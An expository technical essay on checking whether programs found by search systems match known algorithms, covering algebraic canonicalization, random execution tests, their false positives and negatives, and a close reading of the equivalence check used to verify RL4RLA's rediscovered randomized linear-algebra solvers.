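# Checking that an AI-discovered program matches a known algorithm: algebraic simplification, random execution tests and their false positives

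## What it means for two programs to match, and what each check can show

Program equivalence checking is the task of deciding whether two programs do the same thing. Compiler writers use it to confirm that an optimized program still computes what the original did, and software teams use it to confirm that cleaned-up code behaves as before. Researchers now also use it to check programs written by search systems and language models. When they report that such a system has rediscovered a known algorithm, they are claiming that its program matches a target algorithm, which is the known algorithm or reference program they compare it with. A search can produce thousands of candidates, far more than anyone can read, so researchers usually automate the comparison. Often, software simplifies both programs algebraically and runs both on random inputs, and a person then spot-checks the accepted pairs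 by inspecting a random sample of them.

A single line of numerical computing is enough to show the two automated parts at work. Given a matrix A and a vector b, the least-squares problem asks for the vector x that brings Ax as close as possible to b. Gradient descent solves it by starting from a guess and moving a little way downhill again and again. With a step size η, one move replaces x by

x − ηAᵀ(Ax − b),

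where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. Multiplying out the bracket gives the same move in another form:

x − ηAᵀAx + ηAᵀb.

The two texts differ when compared symbol by symbol. Canonicalization rewrites each program under fixed algebraic rules until it reaches a standard form. Suppose the rules are to multiply out every bracket, move plain numbers such as η to the front of each term, and put the terms in a fixed order. The factored form then becomes the expanded one, which the rules leave unchanged, so the two texts match.

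An execution test runs both programs on the same sampled inputs and compares their outputs, without analyzing the algebra. Let A be the single column (1, 2), b the column (3, 4), x the number 1 and η = 0.1. In the factored form, Ax − b is (−2, −2), multiplying by Aᵀ gives −6, and the new x is 1 + 0.6 = 1.6. In the expanded form, AᵀA is 5 and Aᵀb is 11, so the new x is also 1 − 0.5 + 1.1 = 1.6. A faulty candidate that subtracts the Aᵀb term instead of adding it would return −0.6 and fail the test. If the sampled b were zero, the faulty candidate would match the target and pass.

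That last outcome, in which a check declares two programs equivalent when they are not, is a false positive. Papers on bug-finding often use the term for a false alarm, which is close to the reverse. A false negative is an equivalent pair that the check fails to recognise. Some systems combine the two checks to reduce false positives. For instance, *RL4RLA* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) accepts a rediscovered linear-algebra method only if canonical forms and test runs both agree.

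### Grades of sameness

Whether the factored and expanded forms match depends on how strictly we define a match. The strictest definition in practical use requires the two programs to have identical text after their variable names are replaced with standard ones. The two gradient steps do not meet this definition.

A looser grade of match requires only that the two programs take the same steps, so the result depends on what counts as a step. Suppose each multiplication is a step, and A has 10,000 rows and 50 columns. The factored form multiplies by A and then by Aᵀ, which takes about a million multiplications per move. A program built on the expanded form can compute AᵀA and Aᵀb once, in about 25.5 million multiplications, and then use only about 2,500 per move, so after 26 moves it has done less work in total. The two programs therefore take quite different steps under this definition, but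 they take the same steps if a step means evaluating the gradient at the current point.

Functional equivalence requires only that two programs give the same output for every permitted input, whatever steps they take. The two gradient steps meet this definition in exact arithmetic. The definition doesn't specify which inputs are permitted or what counts as output, and *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 2,400 program pairs, needed different definitions of these for different parts. For pairs of C programs that differ by the removal of useless code, it requires identical internal states at all corresponding points. For assembly programs, it compares only the designated output registers. For programming-contest entries, only the answers to valid inputs matter, so a recursive Fibonacci program and one with a loop are equivalent.

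The definition of a match must also account for programs that may run forever. In *Automatic Equivalence Checking of UF+IA Programs*, Lopes and Monteiro use partial equivalence, which requires two programs to produce the same observable results whenever both start in the same state and both finish. Under this definition, a program that never finishes is partially equivalent to every other program, so a claim of rediscovery also needs evidence that the candidate stops.

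Two randomized programs can match by having the same output distribution, even if their individual runs differ. Suppose one program picks a row of A by drawing a random row number, and another shuffles all the rows and takes the top one. Each returns every row with the same probability, but they will usually return different rows when started from the same random seed, so comparing single runs would wrongly reject the match. A tester has to compare output frequencies over many runs, or give both programs the same random choices, which works only if they use those choices in the same way.

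The last grade is the same output within a tolerance, the largest numerical difference that a test still counts as agreement. Computers round numbers, and the result can depend on the order of operations. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The two gradient steps can disagree in the same way, so a test that required identical digits could reject them. However, a chain of accepted comparisons does not show that the first and last programs match, because program P may be within tolerance of Q, and Q within tolerance of R, while P and R differ by more than the tolerance.

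### Why "the same algorithm" has no agreed definition

Claims of rediscovery usually concern an algorithm rather than the function it computes. A program that returns sorted lists has not necessarily rediscovered quicksort, because other algorithms sort lists too. The logician Richard Shore once asked for a precise relation that holds when two programs express the same algorithm, and listed the problem among "probably pie-in-the-sky" ones. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no such relation exists.

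Competent people can disagree about whether two programs implement the same algorithm. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers can either take remainders or subtract repeatedly. For 1,000 and 3, the remainder version needs two divisions, while the subtraction version needs 335 subtractions. Most mathematicians call both "the Euclidean algorithm", but someone who had to run them might well consider them different algorithms.

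Whether two programs match also depends on how they will be used. Suppose a program must compute f(g(x)), where g(x) is a long string. It can store the whole string, which is fast but uses a lot of memory, or recompute each character whenever f needs it, which is slow but uses little memory. The difference may be an implementation detail on a large computer, but it may determine whether the program can run at all on a small device.

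Blass and colleagues find that it remains hard to say whether two algorithms are the same even when the judge and the purpose are fixed, because small changes add up. In their example, a grader sorts exam papers by dividing them into piles of roughly s, sorting each pile by inserting papers one at a time, then merging the piles in pairs. This is mergesort when s = 1, but when s is the size of the whole stack it is insertion sort, a different method that is much slower for large stacks. Moving from one value of s to the next seems a matter of convenience, and a reasonable person might say at every step that the algorithm had not changed. If sameness carried over along chains, as an equivalence relation must, mergesort and insertion sort would be the same algorithm.

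I find the argument persuasive against a single all-purpose definition, but it leaves room for narrower ones that state what they disregard.

Lessard and Udell (2025), in *Algebraic characterization of equivalence between oracle-based iterative algorithms*, supply one such definition for iterative optimization methods. They treat the gradient as an oracle, a black box that the method queries, and call two methods oracle equivalent if, suitably started, they send it the same sequence of queries. One of their examples keeps two vectors, u and v. It queries the gradient g at the point −u + 2v, replaces u by 3u − 2v + g/5, and replaces v by the old u. The rule looks like some exotic momentum method. But write y for the query point and work out the next one:

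−(3u − 2v + g/5) + 2u = −u + 2v − g/5 = y − g/5.

This is ordinary gradient descent with step size 1/5. To detect such equivalences automatically, Lessard and Udell compute each method's transfer function, a ratio of polynomials that encodes how every query depends on earlier gradient answers, and check whether the two ratios are equal. This works only for methods whose updates are linear in the stored vectors and the oracle's answers and stay the same from one iteration to the next, which excludes shrinking step sizes. Even within this class, they need two looser notions of equivalence besides oracle equivalence, one for methods whose queries line up only after a time shift and one for methods that query different but related oracles.

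Other definitions give different answers. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) identifies an algorithm with a set of execution traces, and by that definition two differently written programs for the identity function on true and false express the same algorithm. Doubrovinski (2025), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, defines a distance between programs instead of a yes-or-no test. One program is turned into another through a chain of transformations, each of which must preserve the function of every program it could be applied to. The distance is the complexity of the most complex transformation in the chain, using the chain that makes this as small as possible. Because only the most complex transformation counts, a long series of small changes never adds up to a large distance, so the exam-paper hybrids would all be close together. An automatic checker can't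 use this distance directly, because Doubrovinski proves that, for any function defined on infinitely many inputs, no ordinary procedure can even roughly estimate it.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Functional equivalence is clearly defined but not easy to check. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation, concerns questions about what a program computes rather than how it is written. If the answer to such a question is yes for some programs and no for others, no procedure can always finish with the correct answer. Whether a program computes the same function as the target is one of these questions.

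No checker can correctly decide equivalence for every pair of programs. Suppose one could, and take any program Q and any input i. Build a new program that runs Q on i, discards the result, and then does exactly what the target does. This new program is equivalent to the target if Q finishes on i, and never outputs anything if Q runs forever. We could therefore use the checker to determine whether Q finishes on i, but Alan Turing showed that no general procedure can do this.

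The theorem rules out a procedure that is always right about all programs, but it still allows a proof for a particular pair, a checker that sometimes gives up, or a procedure that is always right about a restricted language. One such language consists of programs that only add, subtract and multiply whole numbers, without loops or branches. Each output is a polynomial in the inputs, so a checker can multiply out both programs' expressions and compare coefficients. The gradient step, taken entry by entry, is a program of this kind.

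Even when the theorem does not apply, the check can take a lot of computation. A product of 30 brackets, each the sum of two variables that appear in no other bracket, expands to 2³⁰ terms, more than a billion. *Self-Supervised Learning to Prove Equivalence Between Straight-Line Programs via Rewrite Rules* (Kommrusch, Monperrus and Pouchet, 2021) gives this growth as a reason not to rely on a sum-of-products form. It also notes that for its richer language of loop-free programs, deciding whether two programs match is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves all cases efficiently.

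Loops make equivalence even harder to prove. Lopes and Monteiro replace each loop with a formula for its variables after n iterations, which lets them prove that a loop counting up is equivalent to one counting down. They do not allow branches inside loops, and the number of iterations of an inner loop cannot depend on the outer loop. Under these restrictions, their algorithm is always correct if the formulas can be found, but no general procedure can find all of them.

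### Two opposite weaknesses

A check is sound if, given its stated assumptions, it never accepts a non-equivalent pair of programs, and complete if it accepts every equivalent pair in its stated class of programs. Canonicalization tends to be sound but not complete, and execution testing tends to be the reverse.

Canonicalization is sound if its rules are correct, because each rewrite then preserves the program's function, and two programs that reduce to the same form must compute the same function. It is complete only if it has enough rules to reduce every equivalent pair to the same form. For example, x − η((Ax − b)ᵀA)ᵀ is another way to write the gradient step, but a set of rules that lacks the identity (BC)ᵀ = CᵀBᵀ will not reduce it to the same form as the other versions, and the check will wrongly report a mismatch.

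S4Eq, a system built by Kommrusch and colleagues, uses a neural network to propose rewrites that might turn one program into another. The rewrites come from 86 rules, such as swapping the terms of a sum or factoring out a common term. Ordinary software confirms that each rewrite applies, so a bad proposal can waste time but cannot produce a false proof. In one case, an 11-step sequence of rewrites links two fragments of C code from GitHub that add up gravitational forces. On 10,000 pairs known to be equivalent, the system found a proof for 97%. It labelled the remaining 300 or so "non-equivalent" only because its search had found no proof.

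Some simplification rules are correct only under certain conditions. S4Eq's rules include replacing b/b with 1, which fails when b is zero. Cancelling a matrix with its inverse requires the matrix to be invertible, and most rules of school algebra hold only approximately when a computer rounds the results. A canonicalizer that applies such rules without checking their conditions can reduce two programs to the same form even though they give different results on inputs where the conditions fail.

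Execution tests err in the other direction, by passing programs that differ. Equal deterministic programs, run in exact arithmetic, give equal outputs on every input, so no test can separate them. But different programs can also agree on every input the tester tries. With rounding, equivalent programs can give slightly different outputs, and too tight a tolerance rejects them. Too loose a tolerance is worse, because a candidate that omits a term that never exceeds the tolerance will pass however many tests one runs.

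### The chance that random tests miss a difference

How likely is a false positive from random testing? Let p be the probability that a randomly drawn input makes the two programs disagree. One test misses the difference with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, the probabilities multiply, and all n tests miss it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Leung, Tse and colleagues (2000), in *Test Case Selection With and Without Replacement*, give the same formula as the probability of finding at least one failure in n tests, 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ, where θ is the share of inputs that cause a failure. If two programs differ on 1% of inputs, 100 tests miss the difference about 37% of the time and 300 tests miss it about 5% of the time.

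| Share of inputs that show the difference (p) | Missed by 100 tests | Missed by 300 tests | Missed by 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |
| 1% | 36.6% | 4.9% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 74.1% | 36.8% |
| 0.01% | 99.0% | 97.0% | 90.5% |

If two programs differ on a fraction p of inputs, it takes about 3/p random tests to reduce the chance of missing the difference to 5%. For a difference that appears on one input in a million, that means about three million tests.

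The 5% is the chance that a program which differs from the target on 1% of inputs will pass, not the chance that a program which passed is wrong. The distinction matters for search systems. If a search submits 10,000 such programs, about 490 will pass 300 independent tests. The formula also assumes that the test inputs were not used to choose the candidate. A search that has tuned its programs on those inputs will favour the ones that match the target on them.

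In most applications nobody knows p, which depends on how the tester draws the inputs as well as on the two programs. Suppose a candidate for the gradient step uses A where the target has Aᵀ. If the test matrices are all symmetric, A and Aᵀ are the same, so p is 0 and no number of tests will reveal the difference. If they are square matrices filled with independent draws from a normal distribution, p is practically 1 and the first test will almost certainly reveal it. Similarly, a candidate that returns the absolute value of a number agrees with a target that returns the number itself on every input between 0 and 1, the default range of many random-number generators. Without a lower bound on p, the number of tests passed is little evidence by itself that the programs match. Mirage, a system that searches for faster GPU programs, restricts the programs it tests so that it can prove an error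 bound.

Hamlet and Taylor (1990) argue in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* that the choice of test inputs should depend on the aim. To gain confidence in a program's daily performance, testers should draw inputs from its "operational distribution", the inputs it will receive in typical use, whereas to find failures they should choose unusual inputs that are likely to cause them. *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (2024) likewise states that any reliability estimate from random tests holds only if the test distribution reflects actual use.

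Two programs are functionally equivalent only if they match on every permitted input, however rare, so testing typical inputs is not enough. The test set should also include unusual inputs, such as zero vectors, matrices without an inverse, negative numbers, and matrices that are not symmetric. Including them can also greatly reduce the number of runs needed to find a fault. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) calculates that a fault which appears in 10% of runs takes 44 runs to catch with 99% probability, and recommends looking for a targeted test that makes a rare fault appear more often. By the same formula, a fault that appears in 0.1% of runs would take about 4,600 runs.

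## Rediscovering randomized linear algebra methods: simplify, run, then inspect a sample

Xiong and colleagues presented RL4RLA, a system that writes programs for randomized linear algebra, at the machine learning conference ICML 2026. Dereziński and Mahoney (2024), in *Recent and Upcoming Developments in Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra for Machine Learning*, describe this field as using randomness to develop better algorithms for common matrix problems. RL4RLA uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to assemble programs from basic matrix operations. Xiong and colleagues report that it rediscovered several methods that experts had taken years to develop. Each reported rediscovery depends on a check that the program matches its target, and RL4RLA accepts a match only if canonical forms and test runs both agree.

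### What the search has to find

One of the targets is a faster version of the gradient step x − ηAᵀ(Ax − b). The speed of gradient descent depends on the condition number of A, the ratio between the most and least A can stretch a vector. At a condition number of 1,000, gradient descent takes about 500,000 steps to remove 63% of the slowest-shrinking part of the error, even with the best fixed step size.

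Preconditioning changes variables to make the problem easier. First, factor A as QR, where the columns of Q have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and R is a square matrix with zeros below its diagonal. Then write x = R⁻¹y and take the gradient step in y:

y − ηR⁻ᵀAᵀ(Ax − b),

where R⁻ᵀ is the transpose of R⁻¹. Multiplying by R⁻¹ turns this back into a step for x:

x − ηR⁻¹R⁻ᵀAᵀ(Ax − b).

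The extra factor R⁻¹R⁻ᵀ is the preconditioner. Because AᵀA = RᵀR, it equals the inverse of AᵀA, so a single step with η = 1 gives the exact solution.

The drawback is that the factorization takes on the order of 25 million multiplications for a matrix with 10,000 rows and 50 columns. Sketching reduces this work by shrinking the matrix first. It multiplies A by a random matrix S with far fewer rows than A, perhaps 400, that nearly preserves lengths, meaning that for every x, the squared length of SAx is within a fraction ε of the squared length of Ax. Factoring SA takes only about a million multiplications, and forming it takes about 2 million more if each row of A contributes to four of the 400 new rows. The resulting R is only approximately right, but with ε = 1/2, a suitable step size still at least halves the error in y at every step, whatever the condition number of A.

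### Programs built from 17 operators

RL4RLA writes each solver as two lists of instructions. One list runs once, as setup, and the other runs at every iteration. Each instruction applies one of 17 operators, such as matrix multiplication, inversion, QR factorization, sketching or row sampling, and stores the result in a named register. The operators accept only inputs of the right type, so every program that the search builds can run. Xiong and colleagues give this program as the system's version of sketched preconditioned gradient descent:

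| Part | Instruction | What the register then holds |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | R₁ ← SKETCH(A) | the random matrix S |
| Setup | R₁ ← QR(R₁A) | R, from the factorization of SA |
| Setup | R₁ ← INV(R₁) | R⁻¹ |
| Setup | R₁ ← R₁R₁ᵀ | R⁻¹R⁻ᵀ |
| Iteration | v₁ ← Ax | Ax |
| Iteration | v₁ ← v₁ − b | Ax − b |
| Iteration | v₁ ← Aᵀv₁ | Aᵀ(Ax − b) |
| Iteration | v₁ ← R₁v₁ | R⁻¹R⁻ᵀAᵀ(Ax − b) |

The program then replaces x by x − ηv₁ and repeats the iteration.

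A search would rarely find all eight instructions at once, so Xiong and colleagues divide the work into stages. Each stage starts from the best program of the previous one and makes the test problems harder in one respect. The first stage uses 5 × 5 systems, for which x − η(Ax − b) is good enough. The next uses matrices with more rows than columns, which make Ax − b too long to subtract from x, so the program must first multiply it by Aᵀ. Large matrices with high condition numbers then favour a preconditioner, and a heavier penalty on computation favours a sketched one. Further stages reward programs that use only a random selection of rows at each iteration.

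Within a stage, the search runs repeated trials, called playouts. In each one, it completes a partial program and runs it on a newly drawn problem. The system scores the result on accuracy, steady progress, amount of computation and numerical stability, then concentrates on the partial programs that led to high scores.

Two other RL4RLA targets are block randomized Kaczmarz and Newton Sketch. Randomized Kaczmarz picks one equation of the system at random and moves x to the nearest point that satisfies it. The block version handles several equations at a time. Newton Sketch fits a logistic regression, a model of yes-or-no outcomes. Newton's method for this problem uses a matrix of second derivatives, XᵀDX, where X holds the data and D is a diagonal matrix of weights that changes from step to step. Newton Sketch approximates XᵀDX by (SD^½X)ᵀ(SD^½X), where SD^½X has far fewer rows than X.

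Xiong and colleagues call the first-stage method, x − η(Ax − b), Landweber iteration. Numerical analysts usually call it Richardson iteration and use Landweber's name for the gradient step with Aᵀ, which is the target of the next stage. Because the names vary, readers need to interpret a claim of rediscovery as a claim about a particular formula.

### Success rates that depend on the check

Xiong and colleagues count a run as successful only if, within its budget, the search produces a program that the equivalence check accepts as the target. They need this check because a high score shows that a program solves the test problems well, but not that it matches the target. With 20 runs per stage, 75–80% of runs completed the full series of stages for each of the four linear-system targets, and 100% did so for Newton Sketch. In a smaller experiment on finding the largest eigenvalue of a matrix,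 all five runs succeeded at all three stages.

The results for individual stages show where the linear-system runs failed. These are the figures for the search method that needed the fewest playouts overall:

| Starting program | Target of the stage | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Empty program | x − η(Ax − b) | 80% |
| x − η(Ax − b) | Gradient descent | 100% |
| Gradient descent | Preconditioned gradient descent | 100% |
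| Preconditioned gradient descent | Sketched preconditioned gradient descent | 95–100% |
| Sketched preconditioned gradient descent | The same with weighted row sampling | 100% |
| Gradient descent | Gradient descent on sampled rows | 100% |
| Gradient descent | Block randomized Kaczmarz | 95% |

Most of the failures occur at the first and simplest stage, whose target has only two instructions. The first-stage figures, including the number of playouts, are identical for all four linear-system targets, so the same four failed runs apparently count against each target. The four success rates are therefore not independent evidence.

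Twenty runs also leave a wide margin of error. If 16 of 20 runs succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 56% to 94%. If the true rate were 86%, all 20 runs would still succeed about 5% of the time. The difference between running all four stages and skipping some is much clearer, because every Newton Sketch run succeeded with all four stages and every run failed when Xiong and colleagues skipped stages.

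These calculations assume the check is always correct. In a set of 20 runs, one wrongly accepted program raises the success rate by five percentage points, and one wrongly rejected program lowers it by the same amount.

### The check, step by step

Xiong and colleagues describe the check in an appendix. First, software reduces the discovered program and the target to canonical form. The appendix gives three example simplification rules. One collapses products of the form AᵀA into a single matrix operation, so a program that builds the product in two instructions can match a program that uses one. Another removes operations that change nothing, such as multiplying by the identity matrix. The third normalizes multiplication by plain numbers, so halving a vector and then doubling it should cancel out.

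If the two forms differ, the pair fails. If they match, the software runs both programs on held-out random matrices and marks the programs as equivalent only if their outputs also agree.

The software runs only the pairs that simplification has matched, so the test runs can catch a false match caused by a faulty rule but cannot detect an equivalent pair that the rules missed. For example, none of the three named rules multiplies out brackets. Unless the full set contains such a rule, the expanded form of the gradient step would not match the factored form.

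Finally, a person inspects a random sample of the accepted pairs. Xiong and colleagues report that they found no false positives in any of their experiments. The appendix limits manual validation to this sample, although the main text mentions it together with automated comparison and could be read as saying that someone checked every success by hand. Because the sample contains only accepted pairs, it can't show whether the software rejected any equivalent pairs.

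RL4RLA uses another kind of canonical form during the search, and it plays no part in deciding whether a run has succeeded. After each new instruction, the system removes dead code, meaning any instruction whose result the program overwrites before using it. Take this program:

v₁ ← Aᵀb, v₁ ← Ax, v₁ ← v₁ − b.

The first instruction has no effect, because the next one overwrites v₁. Removing it leaves the two-instruction program for Ax − b. If the search has already reached that program by another route, it merges the two records and combines their information. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, more than half of search steps typically led to a program the system had already visited, and merging cut the total number of playouts by a factor of roughly two to three.

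After removing dead code, the system merges two programs only if they are identical. It doesn't simplify them algebraically first, so Aᵀ(Ax) and (AᵀA)x remain separate. Missing a merge only wastes some search time, but missing a match in the final check can turn a success into a failure. The high rate of merging therefore doesn't show that the final check works.

### What the published description leaves open

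The appendix does not give enough detail for an outsider to rebuild the final check. It presents the three simplification rules as examples, so the full set could contain others, including incorrect ones. It omits the number and kinds of held-out matrices, so a reader cannot fill in n or plausibly estimate p in (1 − p)ⁿ, the formula for the chance of missing a difference. It also omits the tolerance and does not specify whether the software compares single steps or final solutions.

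The appendix also doesn't explain how the software compares programs that make random choices, as most of the main targets do. It omits the size of the hand-checked sample too, and finding no false positives in ten pairs is much weaker evidence than finding none in 300. The stage-by-stage results cover eight sets of 20 runs for each of three search methods, so the linear-system experiments could have produced up to 480 accepted pairs to sample from.

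Xiong and colleagues write that their code release will include the canonicalization software. Two undated documents from an outside audit describe that release. *Evidence boundaries and provenance* identifies a public repository with an open-source licence and records one test of it, a dry run that read a configuration file without starting a search. *Active claim matrix* checks six of the paper's claims against its text and tables, but reruns none of the experiments. The audit appears to be part of a reproduction challenge for AI agents, whose guide, Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, asks for a page on each major claim. The equivalence check is not among the six claims, and neither document mentions the canonicalization software, so it is unclear whether the released code contains the missing rules and settings.

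### A preconditioner in the wrong order

The last setup instruction in the program above multiplies R⁻¹ by its transpose, which gives R⁻¹R⁻ᵀ. RL4RLA's library also has an operator that puts the transpose first. If the search chose that operator instead, the program would have the same number of instructions and use the same matrices, but its preconditioner would be R⁻ᵀR⁻¹. This is generally a different preconditioner because matrix multiplication depends on order.

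(Xiong and colleagues sometimes write the factorization as A = QR⁻¹, so that their R is the inverse of the one used here. In that notation the correct preconditioner is RRᵀ and the near-miss is RᵀR.)

Let R have rows (1, a) and (0, 1). Its inverse has rows (1, −a) and (0, 1), and multiplying out gives:

- R⁻¹R⁻ᵀ has rows (1 + a², −a) and (−a, 1).
- R⁻ᵀR⁻¹ has rows (1, −a) and (−a, 1 + a²).

The first minus the second has a² and −a² on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. To see the effect on a solver, take A = R and choose b so that the correct solution is (1, 1). Start from x = (0, 0) and take one step with η = 1. The correct program lands on the solution for every a. The near-miss gives these results:

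| a | Size of the difference, a² | Near-miss after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | (0.999999, 1.000001) |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | (0.989, 1.0111) |
| 1 | 1 | (−1, 4) |

With a = 1, any reasonable test reveals the fault. With a = 0.001, a test with a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ accepts the near-miss.

Canonicalization should catch the fault, because the two products have different forms, unless one of its rules sorts the factors of every product alphabetically. Such a rule is harmless for ordinary numbers, since 2 × 3 equals 3 × 2, but a programmer could easily apply it to matrices by mistake. It would then reduce both preconditioners to the same form, and if the test matrices also had small values of a, the near-miss would pass both checks. Nothing suggests that RL4RLA's software contains such a rule, but the published description does not exclude it.

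The two preconditioners are identical exactly when R is diagonal, that is, when the columns of A are perpendicular, so testing on such matrices cannot reveal the fault. The lengths of the columns don't matter. A matrix with two perpendicular columns, one of length 1 and the other of length 1,000, has a condition number of 1,000 but still can't be used to tell the correct program from the near-miss. A tester who included ill-conditioned matrices to make the test demanding could therefore still miss the fault.

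Xiong and colleagues build their test matrices as UΣVᵀ, where Σ sets the condition number and V mixes the columns. With a random V, the columns are usually far from perpendicular unless the condition number is close to 1. The fault is therefore hardest to detect on their matrices with low condition numbers and should be easy to detect on their ill-conditioned ones. If the held-out set includes ill-conditioned matrices, the test runs protect well against this near-miss.

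Sketching also helps expose the difference, because the columns of SA usually are not perpendicular even if those of A are. With a sketch of 400 rows and columns of length 1, a is typically about 1/√400 = 0.05, so the preconditioners differ by about 0.0025. A test with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ would easily detect this if both programs use the same sketch.

### Comparing final answers hides the algorithm

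Running both programs until they stop improving and comparing their answers is a reasonable test of whether a solver works, but a poor way of identifying which algorithm it uses. A least-squares problem whose matrix has linearly independent columns has exactly one solution, so every solver that converges to it gives the same answer.

The near-miss would pass such a test even with a = 1. It diverges with η = 1, because one component of its error grows by a factor of about 1.6 at each step. But with η = 2/3 it converges, and its error eventually shrinks by about a quarter per step. After 100 steps its answer matches the correct program's to about 12 decimal places. Tuning the step size separately for each program would therefore remove the clearest sign that they differ.

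Xiong and colleagues applied four of the discovered programs to a dataset of 463,715 songs, using 90 audio features to predict the year of release. Preconditioned gradient descent and its sketched version both ended with a relative residual (the length of Ax − b divided by the length of b) of 0.869. Judged only by their final residuals, the two programs would seem equivalent, although one factors the whole matrix and the other factors a sketch of it.

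For comparison, Xiong and colleagues also ran AlgoTune, which uses a language model to speed up existing code. On the linear systems, they accepted any answer with a relative residual below 0.01. AlgoTune produced standard, non-random solvers without sketching for all of these tasks. The residual threshold suited AlgoTune's purpose of solving the problem quickly, but it could not have shown which algorithm AlgoTune had found.

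Two answers can both have small residuals and still be far apart. Let A be the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.001, and let b = (1, 0.001). The solution to Ax = b is (1, 1). The answer (1, 0) has a relative residual of about 0.001 and would pass easily, although its second entry is 0 instead of 1.

The choice of b can also hide differences. By default, Xiong and colleagues generate b so that some x satisfies every equation exactly. On such problems, randomized Kaczmarz and gradient descent converge to the same x. With contradictory equations such as x = 1 and x = 3, gradient descent converges to the least-squares solution, x = 2, but Kaczmarz keeps jumping between 1 and 3 because each step satisfies one equation exactly.

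Comparing single steps from the same starting point with the same step size is safer. When A, b and any random choices are fixed, the correct program and the near-miss both replace x with Bx + c, where B is a matrix and c a vector. With 50 unknowns, a step from the zero vector gives c, and steps from the 50 vectors with one entry equal to 1 and the rest 0 then give B. If two programs of this form agree on all 51 steps, they agree from every starting point for that A and b, apart from rounding. The tester still has to vary A, because the two preconditioners are the same for some matrices.

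Comparing single steps can separate programs that differ only in scale. If a program computes twice the target's direction, halving its step size makes the two identical. Whether that counts as a match depends on the definition, but canonicalization and the test runs have to use the same one. If canonicalization discards the factor of 2 and the test runs keep it, the combined check will reject the pair.

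### Random draws

If two copies of the same sketched solver draw different sketches, their first steps differ, but both eventually arrive at the same solution. Comparing only their final solutions therefore removes the disagreement caused by chance, but it also hides most of the differences between algorithms.

Loosening the tolerance is no better. With 400-row sketches of a matrix with orthonormal columns, entries of the preconditioner typically differ by 0.05 to 0.1 between two independent draws. A tolerance wide enough to allow for this would also let the near-miss pass, since it differs from the correct preconditioner by about 0.0025.

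The simplest way to make two sketching programs comparable is to draw the sketching matrix S once and give it to both. Sharing a random seed is not enough if one program draws an extra random number before it sketches, because its later draws will no longer match the other program's. Intercepting the calls to the sketching operator and returning the same matrix to each program is more reliable.

Row sampling is harder, because the probabilities are part of the algorithm. Xiong and colleagues' curriculum ends with a method they call leverage-score subsampling and describe as sampling by row norms, or lengths. A row's leverage score measures how much it matters to the solution, and equals the squared length of the corresponding row of Q. If "row norms" refers to the rows of A, the two rules can differ widely. For a matrix with rows (10, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 1), sampling in proportion to length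 picks the third row about 5% of the time. Sampling in proportion to leverage scores picks it 50% of the time, because it is the only row with information about the second unknown.

If a tester makes the test repeatable by telling both programs which rows to use, programs that use these two rules will take the same steps, because they differ only in how they select rows. The tester therefore needs one test that gives both programs the same rows and compares their steps, and another that compares how often each program selects each row.

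Smaller differences take more draws to detect. A few dozen draws are enough to distinguish 5% from 50%, but the difference between 50% and 51% only reaches twice the standard error at about 10,000 draws.

### The arithmetic of requiring both checks

Requiring two checks to agree reduces false positives, but how much it helps depends on whether they fail on the same pairs. Suppose that canonicalization wrongly matches 2% of non-equivalent pairs and that the test runs wrongly pass 5% of them. If the failures are independent, both checks fail on

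2% × 5% = 0.1%

of non-equivalent pairs. If every pair that fools canonicalization also fools the test runs, both fail on 2%, and the test runs add no protection.

The difference is large in a search that produces many wrong candidates. Suppose the search submits 1,000 programs that differ from the target and 100 that match it, and the checks accept all 100 matches. If the checks fail independently, about one of the 101 accepted programs is wrong. If their failures coincide, 20 of 120 are wrong, or about 17%.

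The test runs will probably miss some of the errors that simplification introduces. Programmers usually test their simplification rules on examples, and they soon find and fix any rule that gives wrong results on them. The faulty rules that survive are those whose errors don't show up on the examples. If the test runs use the same kinds of matrix, the errors won't show up there either. This could happen with the rule that sorts matrix factors, which was developed and tested on matrices with nearly perpendicular columns.

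The useful measure is therefore how often pairs that canonicalization has wrongly matched also pass the test runs. One way to study this is to plant errors. In an eight-instruction program, a tester can replace each operator in turn with any other that accepts the same types, discard the few results that are still equivalent to the target, and record which of the rest pass each check. Swapping the two transpose operators would be one of the first errors to try. Running both checks on every planted error, including those that canonicalization rejects, would show whether the same errors get past both.

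### Matches that the check misses

Requiring both checks to agree has the opposite effect on false negatives, because either check can reject an equivalent pair. If canonicalization misses 10% of true matches and rounding makes the test runs reject 2% of the remainder, the combined check accepts

0.90 × 0.98 = 88.2%

of them. A search that really found the target in 90% of runs would then appear to succeed in about 79%, unless it later found the target again in a form that the check recognised.

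RL4RLA's operators allow another version of the sketched preconditioner that such a check could easily miss. Instead of factoring SA, a program can multiply it by its own transpose and invert the result, which gives

((SA)ᵀSA)⁻¹ = (RᵀR)⁻¹ = R⁻¹R⁻ᵀ.

This takes four setup instructions, like the original, and gives the same preconditioner in exact arithmetic. To match the two, canonicalization would need a rule that RᵀR = (SA)ᵀSA, where R comes from the factorization of SA. None of the three rules that Xiong and colleagues name covers this identity.

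Even with such a rule, the test runs could reject the pair. Multiplying SA by its transpose squares the condition number. If SA has a condition number of a million, the alternative version retains about 4 correct digits of the 16 in double precision, whereas the original retains about 10. With a strict tolerance, the two versions match on well-conditioned matrices but not on ill-conditioned ones. A numerical analyst might agree with the rejection, because avoiding this loss of accuracy is a main reason for using a QR factorization.

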